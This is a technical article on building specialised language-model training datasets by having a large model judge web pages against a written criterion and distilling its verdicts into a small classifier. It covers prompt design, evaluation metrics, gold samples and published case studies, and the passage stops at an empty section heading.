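# Filtering web text into specialised datasets with a criterion judged by a language model: how to do it and how to check it

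## What filtering web text by a written criterion involves

Filtering web text by a written criterion is a way to assemble training data for language models, which learn to produce text by predicting the next word in very large amounts of it. A curator who wants a collection of mathematics pages, for example, describes in plain language what a page must be to qualify. A large language model judges each page in a sample against this description. The curator then uses these judgements to train a much smaller classifier, which applies the same criterion to billions of pages with far less compute than the large model would need.

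The *criterion* is the curator's rule, and the *filtering prompt* is the text that gives a language model this rule. The *teacher* is a large model given this prompt, and the *student* is a small classifier trained on the teacher's outputs. This training is called *distillation*.

### Rare pages in a very large corpus

A web corpus is a very large collection of text from crawled web pages. Most public ones start from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 that crawls the web about once a month and gives the results away. The August 2026 crawl contains 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). Common Crawl says the whole archive exceeds 300 billion pages.

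Any one subject makes up very little of this text. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (Essential AI, 2025) estimates that mathematics accounts for less than 0.5% of Common Crawl. The estimate depends on Essential AI's own automatic subject labels, which marked 116 million of 23.6 billion documents as mathematics, so errors in the labels carry over into it. *GPT-4o as the Gold Standard* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses 5,000 random snippets from OpenWebText, a much smaller web collection. Its counts work out at roughly 4% about climate change and 2.5% about artificial intelligence. Even half a percent of an archive the size of Common Crawl is more than a hundred million pages, which is why people filter for them.

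Instead of filtering a crawl, dataset builders can take text from a trusted source, as builders of medical models often do with PubMed, the index of biomedical literature. Zhang and colleagues argue that many fields have no such source, and that relying on one ignores whatever the rest of the web holds. PubMed contains what medical researchers write for each other, so it leaves out text such as a nurse's guide to dressing a wound. Material on a subject that changes weekly, such as an election, is scattered across the web.

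Having a large model process every document is too expensive. Zhang and colleagues estimated that one pass of GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, over OpenWebText's 13.5 million snippets would cost about $67,000, or half a cent per snippet of roughly a thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Essential AI's 23.6 billion documents average about the same length, so applying a single criterion to them at that price would have cost about $117 million. Zhang and colleagues' system, SIEVE, trains a cheaper student model on GPT-4o's judgements of a few thousand well-chosen snippets, which cut the cost of their climate filter to $120.

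### From hand-written rules to copied verdicts

Curators first tried to clean web text with hand-written rules. C4, a dataset from 2019, kept only lines that ended in a full stop or similar mark, and dropped any page containing a curly bracket, the filler text "lorem ipsum" or a word from a list of bad words. Such rules take very little computation and anyone can read them, but they check only surface features of the text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested C4's rules separately in *The FineWeb Datasets* and found that the punctuation rule alone removed about 30% of the text. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) point out in *PROPELLA-1* that this rule fails outright in languages that do not end sentences with punctuation. A rule can occasionally identify a subject by its notation. The builders of the OpenWebMath dataset looked for LaTeX, which mathematicians use to typeset formulas,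 but most subjects have no such marker.

A further step was to train classifiers on trusted text. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one on Wikipedia, books and pages linked from well-received Reddit posts, and used it to select pages from Common Crawl. The approach still works well, and DCLM-baseline, a strong open dataset from 2024, was built by ranking pages with a classifier whose positive examples came from instruction data for chatbots and from the Reddit forum r/ExplainLikeImFive. But the criterion in such a filter is defined only by examples. A page passes because it resembles the positive ones, so a curator who dislikes the results cannot fix them by rewording the criterion.

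*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a written criterion to filter Python code. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples for their "educational value for a student whose goal is to learn basic coding concepts". The researchers then trained a random forest, a classifier that pools many decision trees, to predict the rating for the rest of a collection of 35 million samples. A small model trained on the filtered code solved 17.68% of HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. A model of the same size that trained for longer on the unfiltered code levelled off at 12.19%.

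Kong, Gunter and Pang (2024), in *Large Language Model-guided Document Selection*, similarly filtered general web pages by asking a model one yes-or-no question, whether the passage is educational and engaging for a college student of science or the humanities. They count it as a major benefit that using a prompt is more flexible than having to find a suitable reference collection.

### The FineWeb-Edu recipe

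The version that most later projects copied is FineWeb-Edu, which Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face made by filtering their own 15-trillion-token web corpus, FineWeb. Their prompt describes a scale from 0 to 5 on which a page collects points:

- one point for some basic information relevant to educational topics, even among advertisements;
- a second for touching on education, though perhaps superficially or in a disorganised way;
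- a third for being fit for educational use and introducing key concepts from school curricula;
- a fourth for substantial, clear teaching material at grade-school level, like a textbook chapter with exercises;
- a fifth for outstanding material that is easy to follow and free of anything complex or non-educational.

The teacher, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had to justify its total in up to 100 words and then state it. Penedo and colleagues tried several formats and found that this additive one worked best, although it is not strictly additive because the second point describes a mediocre page more than a further merit. They aimed the prompt at school-level knowledge to stop the teacher from favouring highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers.

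The teacher scored 460,000 pages drawn at random from one crawl. To build the student, Penedo and colleagues took an existing embedding model, which turns a page into a list of numbers that reflects its content. They left that model unchanged and fitted a linear regression on top to predict the teacher's score. They trained on 410,000 of the scored pages and held back 50,000 for testing. They rounded the student's predictions and kept pages that scored at least 3, the *cut-off*. Running the student over all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 graphics processors, and the filtered dataset contained 1.3 trillion tokens. At that cut-off, the student had an F1 score (defined below) of 82%, measured against the teacher's scores.

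Idahl and colleagues call this pipeline the dominant approach since 2024, and it is still in use. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) repeats it for Arabic, with Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher and 100,000 labelled pages. *IMU-1* (2026) reuses the FineWeb-Edu student on a different corpus, with a cut-off of 2.75 in the first stage of training and 3.2 in the second. The training data for *EngGPT2* (2026) includes FineWeb-Edu and FineMath, a mathematics dataset with pages scored on its own 0 to 5 scale for clear reasoning and step-by-step solutions.

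### About the subject, or good?

Curators of specialised data usually want pages that are about the subject and of good quality. A single prompt often mixes these two criteria.

Zhang and colleagues used separate prompts for topic and quality. Their climate prompt lists topics that count, from carbon emissions to environmental justice, but includes nothing about accuracy or writing, so a muddled page on sea levels passes as easily as a clear one. Their quality prompt covers spelling, factual reliability, coherence, depth and neutrality, and a good page on any subject can pass, so selecting good pages about climate change requires both prompts.

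FineWeb-Edu's prompt is nominally about quality, but "relevant to school curricula" partly describes subject. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a web corpus by topic and by format (tutorial, academic writing and so on), then trained models on data that matched FineWeb-Edu's mixture of topics and formats without using its page-by-page scores. Matching the mixture alone kept up to 84% of the filter's benefit. Much of what looks like selection for quality may therefore be selection for certain kinds of page. Confusing the two can also lead a curator to discard good material. Idahl and colleagues note that a closely reasoned legal analysis may get a low educational score because it wasn't written as a lesson. On a scale like FineMath's, a low score could mean either that a page is not mathematics or that it explains mathematics badly.

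Separate labels avoid this. Essential AI labels each document separately for subject, reasoning depth, technical correctness and type of page, so a researcher who wants a chemistry corpus can select chemistry, drop the product listings and then keep the pages with the most reasoning. For one of its mathematics datasets, the company took all 116 million documents labelled as mathematics, then ranked them with FineMath's student model. Ready-made labels limit the curator to distinctions someone else chose. For example, Wettig and colleagues' scheme of 24 topics has no separate label for mathematics, which falls under "Science & Technology".

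### The chain from intention to trained model

The whole job runs through six stages:

intention → filtering prompt → teacher's verdicts → student's verdicts → kept dataset → trained model

Each arrow can fail on its own. For example, the curator can write a criterion that doesn't match what they want. Zhang and colleagues' prompt for obscure knowledge contains an instruction to "focus on the overall relevance to artificial intelligence", apparently left over from another of their prompts. A teacher that followed it literally would focus on whether a text is relevant to AI instead of whether the knowledge in it is obscure.

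Even with a good prompt, the teacher model can be too weak to apply the criterion. Kong and colleagues gave the same question to three sizes of Llama 2, and the smallest answered yes for about 98% of the pages. A student model would have learned almost nothing from those answers about which pages to drop, however accurately it copied them. A model trained on the resulting data averaged 57.4 on a set of reasoning and comprehension tests, slightly below the 58.1 of a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

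The student model can perform worse than a good teacher. With the largest Llama 2 as teacher, the F1 of Kong and colleagues' student models rose from 0.78 to 0.84 as their size increased from 85 million to one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The cut-off score then determines how much text is kept. *GneissWeb* (2025) notes that FineWeb-Edu yields 1.3 trillion tokens at a cut-off of 3 and 5.4 trillion at 2, although the prompt, teacher and student are the same.

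A dataset that matches its criterion may not produce the model the curator wanted. In Wettig and colleagues' experiments, selecting data with the FineWeb-Edu filter raised a small model's score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, from 30.3 to 34.3, but lowered its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 57.5 to 56.0. Whether this result counts as a failure depends on the model's intended use.

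A curator learns little about the other arrows by checking one. Projects most readily report agreement between student and teacher, which covers the third arrow. High agreement shows that the student reproduces the teacher's judgments, but whether the dataset is right also depends on the other four arrows, which need their own evidence.

### The basic measures

Much of that evidence consists of counts. For example, a curator might draw 1,000 pages at random, 50 of which meet the criterion, and run the student model on them.

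| | Meets the criterion | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student keeps | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Student drops | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

- **Prevalence** is the share of all pages that meet the criterion: 50 / 1,000 = 5%.
- **Precision** is the share of kept pages that meet it: 40 / 60 = 67%.
- **Recall** is the share of qualifying pages that the student keeps: 40 / 50 = 80%.
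- **F1** combines precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73.
- **Balanced accuracy** averages the correct rate on qualifying pages and the correct rate on the rest: (40/50 + 930/950) / 2 = 89%.
- **Cohen's kappa** is the agreement between two labellers after subtracting what chance alone would give: (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

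Kappa adjusts agreement for the amount expected by chance. The student's decision matches the correct one on 40 + 930 of the 1,000 pages, so observed agreement is 0.970. A student that kept 6% of pages at random, when 5% qualify, would correctly keep 0.06 × 0.05 of all pages and correctly drop 0.94 × 0.95, giving a chance agreement of 0.896. Kappa is then (0.970 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or 0.71, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

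The same student model scores 67%, 73%, 80%, 89% or 97%, depending on the measure. The 97% is plain accuracy, on which a filter that dropped every page would still score 95%. Projects publish different measures, so their headline figures cannot be compared directly. Penedo and colleagues and Kong and colleagues give F1, Zhang and colleagues give balanced accuracy, and *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* uses a variant of kappa.

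The formulas also don't specify whether the labels for the 50 qualifying pages come from the teacher or from a *gold sample*, a set of documents that people or stronger models have labelled with care and whose labels testers treat as correct. Suppose a teacher looking for mathematics also accepts biographies of mathematicians, which make up 25 of its 50 acceptances. A student that copies every verdict has a precision of 100% and a kappa of 1 against the teacher's verdicts, but its precision is 50% against a gold sample labelled by a reader who wanted mathematics.

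## Writing the filtering prompt

A teacher that accepts biographies of mathematicians is making a mistake only if the curator doesn't want them. The curator has to decide whether such pages count and state the decision in the filtering prompt, which is the teacher's only information about the project. If the prompt doesn't cover these pages, the teacher will still accept or reject each one, perhaps inconsistently.

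### What five published prompts let in

Zhang and colleagues printed all five prompts they used for SIEVE, so readers can examine them and consider which pages would pass. The prompts follow a similar pattern, in which GPT-4o reads a snippet, ignores any abrupt beginning or end, compares the text with a list of topics or qualities, thinks step by step, and finishes with PASS or FAIL. The lists mostly determine the domain.

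The climate prompt's list of signs of relevance includes global warming and rising sea levels, but also energy, technology innovation, agriculture, landfill and chemistry. If the list is taken literally, a lesson on titrating an acid contains a sign of relevance to climate change. In a later, stricter step, GPT-4o must assess whether the snippet discusses causes, effects or solutions, or otherwise adds to the understanding of climate change. GPT-4o seems to have relied mostly on this step, since only about 4% of a random sample passed, and pages on energy, farming, technology and chemistry probably make up more of the web than that. A weaker teacher might rely on the list instead. Even a strong teacher could either accept or reject an article on recycling rates that never mentions the climate.

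The "politics" filter is narrower than its name because its prompt is about presidential elections. It should reject a page on a parliamentary vote in Norway or a city's zoning dispute. But the prompt's signs of relevance include economic policies, foreign policy, social issues and "external events or crises that may influence the election", which could describe most of the news in an election year. Someone who downloaded the resulting dataset under the label "politics" would miss pages like the one on the zoning dispute and might be surprised by how much economic news the dataset contained.

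The AI prompt gives a very long list of things to include and no exclusions. The list includes software that processes or analyses human language, which covers a spell checker, and companies that contribute significantly to AI research, which might admit a report on Google's quarterly results.

To select mainstream knowledge, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether a snippet contains obscure knowledge "that less than 10000 people know and understand", and kept the snippets for which it answered no. Nobody can look that number up, so GPT-4o had to guess from examples such as extinct languages, rare medical conditions and uncommon species. The filter keeps snippets with common knowledge, but also those with no knowledge at all, such as a login page or a list of prices. It drops an ordinary encyclopaedia article on a rare disease. It may also drop an introductory text with one esoteric paragraph,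 because the question is whether the snippet *contains* obscure knowledge.

This is also the prompt with the stray instruction to focus on artificial intelligence. The topic prompts share a sentence about cut-off snippets that ends with this instruction, and only the subject changes between prompts. Most likely somebody copied the AI version and forgot to change the subject. This is an easy mistake to make with any template, and reading the finished prompt once from start to end is an easy way to catch it.

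The quality prompt has a different gap because it contains no rule for combining the qualities it lists. A well-written opinion column is coherent but not neutral, and the prompt leaves the weighting of the two to GPT-4o.

### Pass or fail, a grade, or a set of labels

The wording of a pass-or-fail prompt sets the threshold for keeping a document. A curator who later finds the dataset too loose has to rewrite the prompt, have the teacher judge a new sample and train a new student. Each of Zhang and colleagues' filters cost between $110 and $800 to build and run, so repeating the process is affordable for one collection of moderate size, but tedious if the curator changes their mind often.

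With a graded score, such as the 0 to 5 scale of FineWeb-Edu, the curator can move the cut-off after the student has scored everything. But the prompt has to describe every grade well enough for a teacher to tell a 2 from a 3, and the curator has only one scale to filter on. If the pages scoring 3 include too many product reviews, raising the cut-off to 4 removes some reviews, but also many pages the curator wanted.

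Fixed labels leave more of the decision about which documents to keep until after labelling. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* labels each document in 12 categories. Three give the subject at increasing detail (science, then mathematics, then algebra), using a public-domain counterpart of the Dewey library codes. Two come from Bloom's taxonomy, which educators use to classify learning objectives. Two give the document type, three cover reasoning depth, education level and technical correctness, and two flag damage from the crawl. If two labels in a category fit, a document can have one as primary and the other as secondary.

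The criterion then becomes a short database query over these labels, and the choices in it matter as much as those in a prompt. For its Top Math dataset, Essential AI kept documents with mathematics as their primary subject, at least basic reasoning and one of the two highest grades for technical correctness. It also restricted the document types, allowing tutorials, personal blogs and comment sections but not academic papers, so the dataset can include a blog post about a theorem but not the paper that proved it. The query for the medical dataset excludes tutorials and requires a second subject label from the sciences or another branch of medicine. A nurse's guide to dressing a wound, the sort of page that PubMed lacks, would probably fail both conditions. Anyone who wants the guide can edit the query and run it again without any new calls to a language model.

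That flexibility depends on the labels meaning what the curator thinks they mean. For the two categories from Bloom's taxonomy, Essential AI gave the teacher model only the label names, without definitions, and relied on its existing knowledge of the scheme. This is reasonable for a well-known scheme, but a curator who disagrees with how the teacher separates "analyze" from "evaluate" has no definitions in the prompt to correct.

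Idahl and colleagues went to the other extreme with propella-1, a family of small models that label documents for 18 properties. Their rubric, the prompt that defines each permitted label, is about 8,000 words long and took roughly two weeks to develop. They started with many candidate properties, merged those that overlapped and removed any that didn't support a separate filtering decision, which left 17. Pilot rounds of labelling then revealed ambiguous definitions and neighbouring categories that overlapped. Late in the process, they added the eighteenth property, a one-sentence English summary, so that English speakers could browse collections in languages they can't read.

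Much of the rubric defines the boundaries between grades. A page counts as "mostly content" if 70–89% of it is meaningful text and "mixed" if 40–69% is. For educational value, the rubric has five grades, a short decision tree, a list of words that suggest educational content, such as "syllabus" and "homework", and several borderline cases with their grades. A page with heavy advertising can be graded no higher than "minimal" unless it has a clear instructional structure.

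The detail appears to help. Some general-purpose models consistently did worse when Idahl and colleagues gave them a compact prompt of about 800 tokens instead of the full one. But the full prompt has about 14,000 tokens, which makes it fourteen times as long as a typical web page of a thousand tokens. Idahl and colleagues used it only when the teacher labelled the training sample. They then trained their own small models on those labels, and these models work with the compact prompt.

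A long rubric is also more likely to contradict itself. For example, the decision tree for educational value gives "moderate" to a tutorial with tasks, checkpoints and solutions but no stated learning goals, because "high" requires explicit goals or a syllabus. Yet the borderline examples give "high" to a tutorial with tasks, checkpoints and solutions. The teacher model could follow either, and a curator who sees similar pages get different grades might blame the model for a conflict in the rubric.

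### What the teacher reads and what it writes

Besides the criterion, a prompt has to specify the unit of judgement. Zhang and colleagues cut their corpus into snippets of 1,024 tokens and judged each one alone. A snippet from the middle of a long article on sea walls may never mention the climate, in which case it fails and that part of the article is missing from the dataset. Judging whole documents avoids these gaps but requires a decision about how much of a document has to qualify. If the prompt doesn't specify a share or a minimum, the teacher has to decide whether one sound proof among forty jokes is enough for a forum thread to pass.

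Pipelines often truncate long documents before passing them to the teacher. The teacher may then mark these documents down as incomplete, and the quality filter would end up removing pages for being long. The SIEVE prompts instruct GPT-4o to ignore abrupt endings. Under propella-1's rubric, a document cut for length may end with a special marker, which the completeness grade must disregard.

Putting several documents into one call saves money, but accuracy can fall if the batch is too large. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested batching while using language models to pick out questions that need long, explanatory answers from about 900,000 user prompts. With Llama-4, batches of up to ten questions worked acceptably. Beyond ten, accuracy dropped sharply and the further savings were small.

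The prompt also determines whether the teacher reasons before its verdict, after it or not at all. In all five SIEVE prompts the reasoning comes first, so it can influence the verdict, because a language model generates each word based on the words before it. Zhang and colleagues mention two drawbacks of this reasoning: it may amplify small differences between repeated runs of the same prompt, and it makes the model's probability for each verdict impractical to extract, so the student learns only from a PASS or FAIL label.

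Jahan and colleagues instead permitted only "yes" or "no", so the probability of each answer could be read. They tried keeping only the verdicts that Llama-4 gave with full confidence, which covered 78% of their test questions, and concluded that this can improve performance. The evidence for that is thin, because the F1 they report for the confident verdicts, 0.7174, is the same to four decimals as Llama-4's score on the whole test set.

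In *Leveraging LLMs for Semi-Automatic Corpus Filtration in Systematic Literature Reviews*, Joos, Keim and Fischer (2025) had the models give a verdict and then two sentences of reasons. Reasons given after the verdict can't change it, but the researchers read them to find out why a model was rejecting papers it should have kept.

### When the teacher is unsure

None of the SIEVE prompts contains a rule for doubtful cases. Experiments by Joos and colleagues suggest that this omission is serious, at least with a small teacher. They used 8,323 papers from a keyword search for a survey on visualising networks in immersive environments such as virtual reality. Human reviewers had already found 88 of them relevant, or about 1%, which is about as rare as many subjects are on the web. The language models saw only titles and abstracts.

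The original prompt included an instruction to discard a paper if it was unclear whether it visualised network data. With this prompt Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, missed 16 of the 88. Its reasons showed that it usually found the right facts and then applied them too strictly. It rejected one paper about graphs on a large display wall because the abstract didn't mention virtual reality, although the prompt listed wall-sized displays as an example of an immersive environment. Joos and colleagues then tried seven other versions, of which these are the most instructive:

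| Prompt | Relevant papers missed (of 88) | Irrelevant papers kept (of 8,235) |
|---|---|---|
| Original: discard when unclear | 16 | 98 |
| Original, but include when unclear | 8 | 176 |
| The same, plus a note that misses are worse than false alarms | 6 | 215 |
| Detailed rules removed: discard only when certain | 1 | 1,690 |
| GPT-5's rewrite: discard when unclear | 7 | 475 |
| GPT-5's rewrite, but include when unclear | 0 | 3,956 |

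Changing "discard" to "include" in the original prompt's tie-breaking rule halved the number of relevant papers missed but let in 78 more irrelevant ones, about ten for each relevant paper recovered. The same change in GPT-5's rewrite recovered seven relevant papers and let in 3,481 irrelevant ones, about 500 for each, possibly because the rewrite repeats the rule in its last line, where a small model may give it too much weight. A curator can't predict the effect of a tie-breaking rule from the rule alone.

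Having a stronger model improve the prompt wasn't reliable either. GPT-5 rewrote it with separate inclusion and exclusion rules and three worked examples, and kept the instruction to discard when uncertain. With this prompt, Llama missed fewer papers, but its precision fell from 42% to 15%. In another version, the researchers removed the detailed rules, explained that missing a relevant paper was the worse error, and asked the model to keep the later manual work low. The model kept 1,789 irrelevant papers, slightly more than without the request about manual work.

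These figures come from one small model on one subject. Joos and colleagues tested the new prompts on the same papers where they had found the errors that inspired the changes, so recall may improve less on fresh papers. Larger models may also respond less erratically. But the same prompt can perform differently with different teachers. With the original prompt, 13 models from late 2025 missed between 2 and 32 relevant papers each.

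Whether the rule should keep or drop doubtful pages depends on what happens next. If a second filter or a human reader will check everything the teacher keeps, keeping doubtful pages makes sense, because later steps can't recover a dropped page. If there is no later check, every doubtful page the teacher keeps goes into the training data. Essential AI avoids choosing in advance by adding an "Indeterminate" label to several categories, for documents with too little information to judge. The query used to select a dataset then determines whether to keep them. For example, the query for its science and engineering dataset drops any document whose reasoning depth is indeterminate.

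### Did the revision help?

Jahan and colleagues ran a rare before-and-after test of a revised definition, though the published figures are misleading. Their first definition described a question that requires an explanation in several sentences and can't be answered with a single fact, a calculation, code or creative writing. Five annotators used it to label 100 questions. The researchers then used their feedback to write a stricter version, which required a question to express one well-defined need for information and excluded requests for personal advice, opinions or recommendations. The annotators labelled a second set of 100 questions with the new definition, and three language models judged that set under both the old prompt and the new one.

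Jahan and colleagues' table shows that the new prompt did not improve every metric, although they write that it did. For GPT-4o, precision rose from 0.71 to 0.95, but recall fell from 0.65 to 0.63. Recall also fell for Llama-4 and Gemini-2.5, and Gemini-2.5's F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.71.

There is a further problem, which shows in GPT-4o's old F1 of 0.64. F1 always lies between precision and recall, and this one lies below both. The explanation is that the old figures are averages of two calculations, one for the questions that qualify and one for those that don't, whereas the new figures cover only the questions that qualify. The published numbers are precise enough to work back to the counts behind them. Of the 100 questions, 56 qualify, and a like-for-like comparison on those looks like this:

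| Model | Wrongly accepted | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 → 2 | 5 → 21 | 0.65 → 0.95 | 0.91 → 0.63 | 0.76 → 0.75 |
| Llama-4 | 24 → 3 | 8 → 23 | 0.67 → 0.92 | 0.86 → 0.59 | 0.75 → 0.72 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 10 → 8 | 17 → 21 | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.70 → 0.63 | 0.74 → 0.71 |

GPT-4o's recall fell sharply, from 51 of the 56 qualifying questions to 35. F1 fell slightly for every model. If both rows are averaged over both kinds of question, GPT-4o and Llama-4 improve on all three measures, and only Gemini-2.5 gets worse on all three. The new prompt made two of the models much stricter. That probably suits someone who has 900,000 candidates and can accept losing a third of the good ones, but not someone whose subject is rare.

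It's also hard to say what caused the change, because Jahan and colleagues replaced more than the definition. They also removed the old prompt's two-step procedure and changed the examples. One old example, a request to identify a former prisoner who had helped train American soldiers, was marked as qualifying even though the definition ruled out requests for a single fact. The new prompt drops that example and gives a reason with each of the others. Any of these changes could have made the models stricter, and a curator would have to make them one at a time to find out which did.

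### A worked example

Suppose a curator wants text for a model that will answer beekeepers' questions, and starts with this prompt: "Is this page about beekeeping? Answer yes or no." The curator finds that the prompt is unclear when trying it on pages that are hard to classify.

One is a shop page for wooden hives, mostly sizes and prices, with two good paragraphs on choosing between a large hive and a small one. Another is a news report on a pesticide ban and its likely effect on wild bumblebees. The last is a forum thread in which beekeepers compare treatments for varroa, a mite that kills colonies. The thread is full of spelling mistakes, and one reply gives a dangerous dose.

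A teacher could defend either answer for at least the first two. The curator has to go back to the purpose. The shop page contains something a beekeeper could use, so it should stay. The news report is about bees, but not about keeping them, so it should go. The thread is exactly on the subject, and its faults are a matter of quality, which a separate prompt can judge later. The revised text might read:

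> Decide whether the web page text below belongs in a collection for people who keep honeybees. Keep the page if at least one full paragraph would help someone manage a colony: housing, feeding, disease, swarming, harvesting, or the law on keeping bees. Ignore menus, prices and advertisements when you look for that paragraph. Drop pages about wild bees, cooking with honey, or bees in general, unless they contain such a paragraph. Do not judge spelling, style or whether the advice is correct, because another check will do that. For example, keep a shop page that explains how to choose a hive, but drop one that gives only sizes and prices. Drop a report on a pesticide ban if it has no advice for beekeepers. The text may be cut off because of its length, so judge only what is there. First quote the sentence you relied on most, then briefly explain your decision. If you still cannot decide, answer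 KEEP. End with KEEP or DROP.

The quoted sentence adds a few tokens per page, but it lets the curator check a verdict in seconds. The rule is to keep doubtful pages because the quality check comes afterwards, although that check would have to include relevance to catch the ones that don't belong.

The new wording may have effects the curator didn't intend. A history of beekeeping in ancient Egypt would probably have passed the vague prompt, but it fails the new one because it doesn't help anyone manage a colony. A contract for renting hives to almond growers could pass or fail. If the curator wants to include the history, the prompt needs another line, which will create borderline pages of its own. The curator wrote the revision to fit the shop page, the news report and the forum thread, so testing it requires new pages. The curator should decide the right verdicts for these before looking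 at the teacher's.

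## Checking the teacher model against people

A curator needs a gold sample, a set of carefully labelled pages used for testing, before paying for a teacher model to label hundreds of thousands of pages. If the teacher applies the criterion differently from how the curator intended, correcting this costs much less before the full labelling run than after it.

### Building the sample

The simplest gold sample is a random draw from the corpus, but it contains very few qualifying pages when the subject is rare. If 1% of pages qualify, 1,000 random pages will include about ten. The curator can use a keyword search, a list of known websites or a small model to find and add pages that probably qualify. These additions make the sample unrepresentative, so the curator has to record each page's chance of selection and weight its result by the inverse of that chance.

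Suppose the beekeeping curator starts with a million random pages. A search for words such as "hive" and "varroa" finds 20,000 of them. The curator samples 400 of these and 600 of the other 980,000, so each sampled page stands for 50 pages in the first group and about 1,633 in the second. People find that 200 of the 400 qualify and 3 of the 600. The teacher accepts 180 of the 200 and 1 of the 3.

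If every page counts equally, the teacher found 181 of 203 qualifying pages, a recall of 89%. With the weights, recall falls to 71%, because the 3 pages from the remainder represent 4,900 qualifying pages that the search missed, compared with 10,000 that it found. If the teacher had accepted one more of those 3 pages, recall would be 82%. The estimate is too unstable to report when one page can change it by 11 points, so this curator needs a broader search or a larger draw from the remainder.

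Checking only the items the teacher accepted doesn't show how many suitable items it rejected. In *CuratorMAS* (Zhang and Feng, 2026), GPT-5.4 looked for wrongly labelled items in two datasets of 3,000 items each. It found 87.8% of the wrong labels in a set of images, but only 29.8% in a set of news articles sorted by topic. Its precision was almost the same on both, at 72% and 74%. Someone who checked only the items GPT-5.4 had flagged would have thought it equally good at both jobs. Part of the gap may come from articles that fit two topics, where it's debatable whether the label is wrong.

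The criterion determines who should do the labelling. Most careful readers can tell whether a page would help someone manage a bee colony. But a prompt about correctness needs labellers who know mite treatments, because most readers wouldn't recognise a dangerous dose in a forum post.

### Measuring agreement between people first

Several people should label the same pages independently, without seeing the teacher's labels. If they often disagree, the teacher can't match all of them, and the curator should check the wording of the criterion before concluding that the model is at fault.

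Mohammed, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models*, measured how much people agreed on a task much like web filtering. To find videos of people interacting, they used language models to keep or discard YouTube search results by title and description. Two experts and two non-experts labelled 1,047 results. Agreement between pairs of people ranged from 0.51 to 0.69 on Gwet's AC1, a relative of kappa that is more stable when one label is much more common than the other. Agreement between the two experts was 0.61, and one of them agreed more with each non-expert than with the other expert.

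With that much disagreement, the rule for combining votes matters a lot. Mohammed and colleagues kept an item only if at least three of the four people voted to keep it, so the 167 items with tied votes counted as "discard". The published recall figures imply that 154 items qualified. If ties had counted as "keep", 321 would have qualified. A model that kept a tied item was marked wrong, although half the panel had also voted to keep it.

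By this strict standard, GPT-5.2 found 53% of the qualifying items with a precision of 29%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 60% with about the same precision. The open model Gemma 4 31B found 86% with a precision of 26%. A list of forbidden words kept 71% of the qualifying items, more than either commercial model, but its precision was only 18%.

The amount of material labellers see can also affect their verdicts. For 298 of the results, people watched the videos as well, and the majority verdict changed for 49 of them. The same issue arises when the teacher sees only snippets or truncated pages. Labels based on the same snippet test whether the teacher follows the prompt, while labels based on the whole page also test whether the snippet contained enough information to judge the page.

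### How many pages are enough

For a random gold sample, the 95% margin of error on a measured rate *p* is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For recall, *n* is the number of qualifying pages in the sample, and for precision it is the number of sampled pages the teacher accepted.

| Qualifying pages | Margin if recall is 80% | Margin if recall is 90% | Random pages needed at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
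| 50 | ±11 points | ±8 points | 5,000 |
| 100 | ±8 points | ±6 points | 10,000 |
| 250 | ±5 points | ±4 points | 25,000 |
| 400 | ±4 points | ±3 points | 40,000 |

A hundred qualifying pages are enough to reject a poor teacher, and about 250 give a figure worth publishing. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many pages. The formula is unreliable when the teacher finds nearly 100% of qualifying pages. A rough rule for that case is that a teacher that misses none of *n* qualifying pages may still miss up to 3/*n* of qualifying pages in general. One prompt that Joos and colleagues tested missed none of 88 relevant papers, so its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%.

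These margins apply when every page is an independent draw with equal weight. They are wider when the weights are unequal, as in the beekeeping example, or when pages resemble each other. For the recall of GPT-5.2 on 154 items, the formula gives a margin of 8 points. Mohammed and colleagues allowed for the similarity of results from the same search, and their interval runs from 42% to 62%, a margin of about 10 points. Pages from the same website also resemble each other, so a curator shouldn't take too many from any one site.

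### A teacher chosen on 100 texts

Published projects often use much smaller samples. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, used 100 texts to choose the teacher for a Romanian version of FineWeb-Edu. Fifty were Romanian web pages, and fifty were English pages from FineWeb-Edu, translated to include more texts with high scores. One master's student in computer science labelled the sample, so agreement between people could not be measured. The translated texts kept the educational scores that the FineWeb-Edu student model had given them, so half of the educational scores used to check the teacher were predictions from another model.

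The researchers compared twelve models, each with an English and a Romanian prompt. They measured the root mean squared error, which is the typical distance from the correct score, with large misses counted more heavily. Gemma 3 12B with a Romanian prompt had the lowest error, 0.96 points on the 0 to 5 scale. But if the errors follow a bell curve, that figure has a margin of error of about 0.13 with a sample of 100, and ten of the other 23 combinations fall within it. The lowest of 24 errors on a small sample is also usually lower than the same combination's error on new texts, because it is partly due to luck.

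The choice was still reasonable. Gemma followed the output format every time, whereas the runner-up failed to 27 times, and a 12-billion-parameter model takes little compute to run. The comparison also showed that translating a prompt can reduce accuracy. Ten of the twelve models scored educational value less accurately with the Romanian prompt, and the error of Llama 3.3 70B rose from 1.00 to 1.48. The sample can't establish whether Gemma was accurate enough. Gemma labelled more than a million pages, and the final dataset kept those that its student model scored at 3.5 or higher. With a typical error of about one point, Gemma could easily put a page on the wrong side of that threshold.

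### Models as gold annotators

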